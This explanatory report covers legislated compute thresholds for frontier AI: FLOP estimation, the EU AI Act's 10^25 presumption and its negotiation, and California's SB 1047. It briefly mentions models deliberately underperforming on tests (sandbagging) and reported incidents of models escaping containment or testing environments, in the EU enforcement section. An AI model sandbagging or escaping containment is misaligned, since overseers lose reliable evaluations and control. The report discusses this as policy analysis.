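# Compute thresholds set by legislatures as democratic control of frontier AI

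## What a compute threshold is and what a law uses it for

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff that separates the largest AI models from the rest by the amount of computation used to train them. Above the threshold, the law applies duties or a legal presumption to the model or its developer. President Biden introduced the first one by executive order in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. The European Union followed with 10^25 in its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, and the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have since set thresholds of 10^26 by statute.

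### Counting the operations

The AI models these laws address are very large sets of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters as the model processes text or other data. Each step of arithmetic this takes, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for the speed of their products. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the quantity of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations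 in a week. Performing 10^25 operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running at their full rated speed, which no real cluster reaches.

Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For language models, developers and researchers use an estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, made up of one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction and about four more operations when the training procedure works out how to correct the error. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still calls the formula the standard approximation and applies it to fifteen models.

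Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient worked case because Meta, which released it in July 2024, published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), give 15.6 trillion as the number of training tokens. So

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the total that Meta reports. That is almost four times the European number and a little over a third of the American one. At the same size, the model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), less than a hundredth of Llama's total.

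A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so N counts only those active parameters. Trinity Large, one of the models in the *UberWeb* table, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. For 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

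It is harder to decide which work counts as "training". After pre-training, the main run, developers refine a model further, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total when they wrote. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose counting by default all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, since newer methods blur the boundaries between phases. They also note that there is no standard method of measurement. The definition hardly matters for a model far from a threshold, but it can determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

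### From compute to risk

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for danger, reasoning that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute but call it a "very crude proxy" for risk, because none of these correlations is perfect.

Loss measures the error in a model's predictions, ideally on data not used in training. Researchers have found that loss falls in regular mathematical patterns, known as scaling laws, as compute, data and parameters grow. This is the best-supported step in the reasoning behind compute thresholds. But each scaling law holds for a given model design and training method, and better methods reach the same loss with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to a lower loss.

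Compute is a rougher guide to capability, which is what the model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which recounts the episode, reasonably argues that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, since people care whether a sum is correct or a car crashed.

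Refinement after pre-training further weakens the relation between training compute and capability. Some techniques improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but add very little to the compute total. Developers have also begun to let models use more compute when answering, which a count of training operations does not include. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

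The risk a model poses depends on more than its capabilities. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers or defenders, and the balance between them depends on factors outside the model. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well institutions can absorb an attack. In addition, a general threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations does not protect against small, specialised tools that are dangerous. MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known biochemical agents, in under six hours after researchers set it to search for the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic.

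### Why count compute anyway

The case for compute depends on what a regulator can know and when. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most appropriate approach for now, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports. It preferred a single figure that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

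Compute is easy to measure. A developer can multiply parameters by tokens, or chips by hours and speed, and compare the results. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the guidelines in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the 6ND estimate. Outsiders can check too, because a company that rents out computing power knows how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

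Capability tests are more informative than compute, but their results are much less clear-cut. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a failed attempt does not prove that the ability is absent. A developer might choose tests likely to give favorable results, and a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a preliminary assessment of eleven possible measures, Heim and Koessler rate compute only "medium" for correlation with risk, below capability tests, but "high" for ease of measurement and resistance to circumvention.

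It matters at least as much that developers can estimate compute before training begins, because large training runs cost so much that companies plan them in detail. Tests, by contrast, require a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. Erben and colleagues estimate, on limited public information, that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will exceed the European threshold. A law can therefore require notice, or protection against theft, while training is still under way.

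The same expense keeps small developers out of the law's reach. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each threshold, assuming Nvidia's H100 chip at 40 per cent efficiency and a price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs 6.9 million dollars. He added half as much again for bugs and failed runs, which gave roughly 10 million dollars for the European threshold of 10^25 and 100 million for the American threshold of 10^26. Many companies had spent more than 10 million dollars on a single training run at the time, but very few had spent 100 million, and Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected. University laboratories and most start-ups fell well below both figures, though a fixed threshold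 excludes fewer of them as computing gets cheaper.

How much weight these arguments deserve depends partly on who makes them. The specialist literature is small and its authors overlap. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the later study for the Joint Research Centre, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The later study is still evidence of how far the defenders' position has shifted. It calls compute the best available proxy before deployment, but gives considerably more space to the ways the proxy fails.

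### Filters, limits on risk, and prohibitions

Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and less final its consequences should be. In their view, compute should serve as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. The law can require some precautions, such as securing the model against theft, as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

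Other laws already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. The threshold is a way to decide which platforms the regulator should examine first, and a platform with 44 million users could still cause harm.

A compute threshold used as a filter differs from a limit on danger itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds, which serve different purposes. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving effective instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a developer must have additional safeguards in place. AI companies wrote the early examples into their own safety policies. A risk threshold directly limits how likely a harm of a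 given severity may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Risk thresholds come closest to what the public presumably cares about. But there is little accident data for estimating the probabilities of harm from AI, and a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to underestimate them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

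They argue that a compute threshold should never be a "risk acceptance criterion", their term for a condition under which a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is too indirectly related to harm. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not necessarily safe, and one trained with more may be harmless, so a parliament that treated its threshold as the boundary of acceptable danger would misunderstand its own law.

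Red lines forbid an outcome, a capability or a use outright. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle common to several industries. The AI Act's prohibitions are in a separate chapter on forbidden practices and apply regardless of how much computation a model took to train.

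A law could in principle use a compute threshold to ban models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for a second, higher threshold above which nobody could develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational consortium working on AI safety. Under the EU, Californian, New York and Illinois laws, a developer who passes the threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 may continue but takes on more duties.

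Even so, measurement alone cannot settle where to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that in mid-2024 a threshold of 10^25 covered the most advanced models on the market, while one of 10^26 probably covered none and so applied only to future models. The lower threshold is defensible if the aim is to supervise models people already use, and the higher one if the aim is to get early warning of what comes next. Erben and colleagues say that science alone cannot easily answer questions such as which models a threshold should capture.

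Deciding how much danger to accept in return for what benefits is an even more political judgement. It involves the value of a human life, the interests of future generations, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they develop or release a model, but they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to make them. The word "regulators" leaves open whether an agency or an elected assembly should decide.

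When a legislature sets a compute threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the public has decided, through its representatives, at least which developers must answer to the state for their largest models. The duties that each statute attaches to its threshold determine whether the public has also decided how much danger those developers may create, or has left that to them.

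## The European Union's 10^25 presumption

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. None of the three institutions that made the law included this number in its opening position. It appears in a leaked negotiating draft of 6 December 2023, two days before the political deal. A draft from eight days earlier has 10^26 instead.

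### How a compute threshold came into the talks

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each amend the proposal and then must agree on one text. Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, call the Commission's proposal of April 2021 "conspicuously devoid" of references to general-purpose AI. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few uses and setting strict rules for risky ones. A company that supplied a pre-trained model would only have had to cooperate with the firms that built products on it.

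The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position would have extended some of the duties for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from a research chair in Grenoble, developers could have avoided even these duties by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies.

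Parliament moved more slowly. By the time it voted on its position on 14 June 2023, ChatGPT had passed 100 million users. Its position would have put binding duties on the developer of every "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model on which others build products. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reprints the central provision, Article 28b. Before release, a developer would have had to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to register the model in an EU database and keep the technical documentation for ten years. Parliament also wanted developers to disclose how much computing power they had used (Stanford CRFM, 2023), but the duties applied regardless of the amount.

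The compute threshold that entered the negotiations that autumn therefore spared most developers the heavier duties that Parliament had voted to place on all of them. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and so negotiated for the governments, wanted two tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models, and this required a boundary between them. The Grenoble analysis says that FLOP came into the debate late and credits the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and to a prominent paper of July 2023 that floated 10^26 as "one simple approach".

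The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigned for strict rules, reported that the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. GPT-3, by then three years old, had used about 300 times the lowest figure, while no known model had reached the highest. The organisation counted two models above 10^25: OpenAI's GPT-4 and, subject to confirmation, one from the start-up Inflection. It counted ten models from six companies above 10^24. The choice of exponent therefore determined whether the upper tier would include no companies, one or two American companies, or most of the leading developers.

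The Future Society, which argued for strict rules from 10^24 upwards, estimated that complying with Parliament's Article 28b would cost about 1.3 per cent of the investment in a model of that size and 0.4 per cent at 10^25. These were rough calculations by an interested party, though it used cautious assumptions such as San Francisco salaries. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be a small part of the budget.

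### The alternatives to counting compute

In an October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google opposed any threshold based on size. It argued that compute tracks capability only as long as the model's design, training method and data stay the same. It also pointed out that two models with equal FLOP can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has vetted its data and tested the result. Google rejected thresholds based on user numbers too, arguing that nobody knows those numbers until after release.

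Google preferred to measure performance, an approach it compared to crash-testing cars, and wanted voluntary codes to define the tests. Much of its criticism of compute as a measure was sound, and researchers who defend compute thresholds accept most of it. But Google admitted that performance tests were "not commonly established or defined". In 2023 its proposal would have left the statute without a usable boundary, and the regulated companies would have helped define one later.

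On 1 December, the Stanford centre proposed that the upper tier depend on a model's demonstrated effect on society, measured, for example, by the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, or queries to it. The legislature would put this principle in the law, but from the start officials in the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, would choose the threshold and could change it quickly. The centre did not suggest a level because developers disclosed too little about how widely people used their models.

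### Three governments and their companies

In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct and, as Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports, no sanctions initially. Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributes this shift to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral AI in France was the most vocal of these, and Aleph Alpha was its German counterpart. The German and French governments argued that regulation would put their developers at a competitive disadvantage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*.

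European businesses disagreed about requirements for foundation models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, supported them. Many of its members were likely to build on other companies' models, and would have borne more of the regulatory burden if the law had exempted those models' developers. DigitalEurope, whose members included large model developers, opposed the two tiers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models would go against the spirit of the whole Act.

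On 19 November, the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that the three governments still did not support the tiered approach when the member states' ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December.

The Future Society did not list Mistral or Aleph Alpha among the six companies above 10^24. A presumption at 10^25 would therefore have left both outside the upper tier at the time, which probably made a binding law easier for the French and German governments to accept. This is an inference, since neither government is on record as giving that reason.

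### Two drafts, eight days apart

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a text for the final round of talks. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) set the presumption at 10^26 FLOP and included a second presumption for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Under this draft, developers already had two weeks to notify the Commission and could argue that their model posed no systemic risk.

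The next known version, the leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) from 6 December, lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. It also removes the presumption based on business users from the article, though having 10,000 such users later became one of the criteria in an annex.

A less conspicuous change narrowed the testing requirement. The November draft required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by standard methods, while the December draft required this only for systemic-risk models. GPT-4 would have fallen below the November threshold for systemic risk but was above the December one. The two changes look like parts of one bargain, in which fewer developers would have to test their models but the leading developer would be among them.

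Neither draft gives a reason for choosing 10^25, and no public document shows who asked for it. The December text is labelled a revision of a "Commission compromise proposal v2", which suggests that the Commission was drafting the text, and Agence Europe reported that the agreed approach was close to the Commission's. But the Commission's earlier versions are not public. Parliament may have demanded the lower number, the Commission may have offered it, or a government may have preferred it to some other concession.

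The negotiators met on 6 December for the trilogue, a closed meeting of Parliament, Council and Commission. They reached a provisional deal on foundation models during the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and on the whole Act two days later. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, put the total at 37 hours and said in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that the long negotiation "demonstrates the vibrancy of our democracy".

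The European Commission explained the threshold afterwards in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. It says the purpose is "to capture the most advanced models" and estimates that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros. Clark had put the cost nearer 10 million dollars, counting rented chips, while The Future Society arrived at 234 million euros by including hardware purchases and a year of salaries. At any of these prices, few organisations could have afforded to train such a model in 2023. The estimates give no reason to think that danger begins at 10^25 rather than at 3 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^25, and the Commission did not claim that it does.

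### How the presumption works

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under recital 111 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, this total covers all computation used to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

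The 10^25 FLOP threshold does not rise automatically as the best models improve, although the definition of high-impact capabilities depends on those models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023 and may be far behind a few years later, yet the presumption still applies to it. The legislators anticipated this, calling 10^25 an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time" for better algorithms and hardware and supplemented with tests of capability.

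A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before training is complete. Under the November draft, the two weeks started only once the model met the requirements. The December draft added the provision for developers who learn in advance that their model will pass.

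Under Article 52, the developer may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk for some other reason. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the argument, the developer is free of the extra duties once it hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer cannot delay them by filing a weak argument.

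The developer bears a heavy burden of proof. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a developer may have to show that certain abilities have not emerged and will not emerge. Good safeguards are not enough, because the test is whether the model poses the risk, and safeguards only reduce it. The procedure resembles that of the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which a large platform can argue that it is not a "gatekeeper". For a model well above 10^25 but well behind the leaders, rebuttal is a way around an outdated threshold, though the Commission decides each case at its discretion.

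The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must find that the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The developer can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

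Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can use an approved Code of Practice to show that they comply. A developer who publishes a model under an open-source licence is exempt from some of the ordinary duties, unless the model is in this class.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it makes itself under powers from the statute. Under Article 97, it must notify Parliament and the Council, and either can block the act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just those who vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

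Parliament gained its veto over changes to the threshold in the last week of negotiation. The November draft would have let the Commission change the threshold by implementing acts, which committees of national officials supervise. The Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that it would defend implementing acts because they gave governments more say, but that it would probably have to concede some cases to Parliament. By 6 December, the text used delegated acts for the threshold, which Parliament can veto.

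### Attempts to revise the number

France was the first government known to have asked for a change. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France urged the Commission in a paper of 20 January 2025 to update the threshold by 2 August, when the duties for developers would start to apply. France's interest had changed since 2023. The threshold had spared the French company Mistral during the negotiations, but LexisNexis cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that place Mistral's Large 2 model above 10^25 FLOP.

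That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that it claimed to have built for a fraction of the usual cost. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, since the class was meant for only the most advanced ones. DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to lower it or to rely more on designation. In 2025 the Commission also mentioned the possibility of adding other thresholds beside the existing one.

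The Commission's July 2025 guidelines kept the threshold at 10^25. At the end of that month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, so the call for change did not come only from governments with companies to protect. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider reform of digital rules. Parliament and the Council could have rewritten the number in a reform bill, whereas a delegated act leaves the drafting to the Commission.

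In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission put the criteria for systemic risk, which were supposed to make the threshold less important, on a separate list of matters that could wait.

By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines. No known delegated act has changed the threshold, so it appears to still be 10^25.

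The scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold, had no members until June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. Until then, the Commission could only have designated a model on its own initiative. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts met in Brussels on 23 November and discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. They had also contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had broken out of containment. The Commission's account does not mention the compute threshold, and the panel has made no known recommendation on it.

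Those incidents led to the Act's first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The dispute is about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and changing the 10^25 presumption would not settle the question.

### Who voted on the number and who could contest it

The AI Act has strong formal backing. The member states unanimously approved the negotiated text in early 2024, according to JD Supra's *EU Unanimously Approves Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May. These votes were on the entire Act, from its ban on social scoring to its rules for border control. Elected representatives therefore accepted 10^25 as part of a package, but it is unclear from the votes how many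 of them preferred it to 10^24 or 10^26, or had considered the question.

The public had almost no chance to help choose the threshold. The presidency's draft of 28 November was marked for restricted distribution. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the new figure, citing the news site Euractiv, whose journalists had seen a compromise document. By then, negotiators had already reached a provisional deal on these models. A week later, Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) still relied on press reports because the final wording was not public.

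Companies and organised groups had better access than the public. Google criticised FLOP thresholds in detail in October, before the public had a text to read, and The Future Society gave negotiators its cost estimates before the final round. Even so, Google lost the argument over compute, and The Future Society did not get the 10^24 threshold it sought. Because access was uneven, the people who debated the number were mostly those who already followed the negotiations closely.

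The number was in practice fixed on the night of 6 December. Members of Parliament had about three months between the deal and their vote, the text became public during that time, and any of them could have objected to the number. But changing it would have reopened a bargain among three institutions shortly before the European elections of June 2024, and nobody expected more than minor revisions.

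Since then, the law has let elected politicians veto changes to the threshold, but not a decision to leave it unchanged. If the Commission proposed 10^26, Parliament or the Council could block it. But a majority that wanted a different threshold would have to either press the Commission to act or amend the statute, and an amendment also requires a Commission proposal. France and Germany have pressed the Commission through official channels. A citizen who thinks the threshold is too high or too low can respond to a consultation or write to a member of Parliament, but members cannot put a new number to a vote either.

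## California's SB 1047, passed and vetoed

In California, unlike in the European Union, any member of the legislature can introduce a bill that sets a compute threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, did so on 7 February 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as President Biden's executive order. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve public versions, so anyone can follow how the definition changed and often why, which nobody outside the negotiations can do for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

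### From "or" to "and"

The bill applied to developers of "covered models". The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough operations that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much in 2024. The second criterion would have covered smaller models as training methods improved. It would also have been hard to apply, because no known model had used 10^26 operations and nobody knew how well one would score.

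By 5 June the performance route was gone, and a condition on cost had taken its place. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations, and the computing power also had to cost more than 100 million dollars at average cloud prices when training began. The bill therefore took effect at whichever of these was larger:

10^26 FLOP, or 100 million dollars ÷ the price per FLOP.

Clark's assumptions put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at 6.9 million dollars before bugs and failed runs, so 100 million dollars would buy about 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computing halved, the same money would buy 2.9 × 10^26. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, estimated that a model above 10^26 FLOP would cost at least 100 million dollars, which would mean that the bill's compute and cost conditions roughly coincided in 2024. On either estimate, cheaper chips would have raised the threshold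 without a vote. As the technology improved, the June version would have covered only larger models, whereas the April version would have extended to smaller ones.

The rules for fine-tuned models changed more often. They mattered because they set how much fine-tuning shifted responsibility for the resulting model from the original developer to the company that fine-tuned it.

| Version | Models trained from scratch | When a fine-tuned model counted as new |
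|---|---|---|
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Never |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars | Fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original training compute |
| Later in June | The same, but a state agency could change the compute number from 2027 | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text, August | The same | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars |

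The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), doubted that the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was in the right place. According to OpenAI, its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. Below the threshold, the original developer remained answerable for changes that other people could make with very little computation, and the committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee safety under that rule.

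### An agency that could raise the number but hardly lower it

The committee responded to this uncertainty by letting a state agency reset both compute numbers by regulation from 1 January 2027, and every year after that. If the agency did nothing, the original numbers would stay in force. The committee saw possible reasons to lower or raise the main number. Models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe. Or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when others had used a thousand times as much compute.

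Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation. The committee described this as one of the limits on the agency's discretion, and used it to reassure critics that the bill would affect only very expensive models. It acknowledged that the legislature might have to act if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

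But the fixed cost figure also limited the power that the committee had just created. In practice the agency could exempt models by raising the compute threshold, but could add hardly any by lowering it. Suppose the agency found in 2027 that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to cover them. A model of that size cost around 10 million dollars to train in 2024 and would probably cost less by 2027, so it would still fall below the cost figure and outside the law.

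The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in nearly 100 AI developers, called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" in a letter to Wiener on 2 August and predicted that they would soon catch many start-ups. It recalled the American export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would cover today's smartphones. This is a fair warning about any fixed compute number, but the bill's cost condition guarded against that problem. The firm argued that start-ups routinely had training costs above 100 million dollars, but the companies it cited had raised more than that from investors, not necessarily spent it on one model.

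In the letter, the firm also counted three existing models above the fine-tuning line of 3 × 10^25 operations. That line applied only to fine-tuned versions of covered models, and all three were original models. The firm correctly noted that the line had no cost condition in July, and the legislature added one in August. But the firm was wrong that the bill put no "guardrails" on the agency, which had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, consider comparable federal thresholds, and consult industry and academics. Criteria this broad could still have justified many different numbers.

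### The duties and the ban

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047*, before a developer began to train a covered model, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol saying how it would test for danger and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and follow it. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

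These duties all aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious crime when done by a person, and other comparably serious harms. Harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

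The developer had to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and testing. If there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm, the developer could not use or release it. An earlier version told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly committee consulted a dictionary, concluded that the word arguably required only that a developer try its best, and replaced it with a prohibition.

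The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties came much closer to a red line than a compute threshold does. Passing 10^26 operations brought paperwork, tests and audits, but did not in itself prevent release. The legislature did not say how likely a catastrophe had to be for the risk to be unreasonable. The developer would judge that first, and if the attorney general sued, a court would decide. No official had to approve a model in advance. The ban also applied only to covered models, so it would not have stopped the release of a cheaper model with the same dangers.

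The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation, and to impose a fine if the violation had caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that had only just passed the cost condition, these maximums were 10 million and 30 million dollars.

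An earlier version had let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training began, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could not test a model before it existed. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so the bill had no equivalent of the European procedure for rebutting the presumption. A developer whose covered model turned out to be harmless would still have had to write the protocol and pay for the audits.

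### Supporters, opponents and Anthropic's list

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Supporters in June included the state council of the Service Employees International Union and The Future Society, which had argued for a lower threshold in Brussels. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it.

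The opponents were mostly trade associations. The Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that included technology groups such as TechNet and groups with no obvious stake in frontier models, such as the California Land Title Association. They wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and feared liability for what other people did with a model. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI also opposed the bill.

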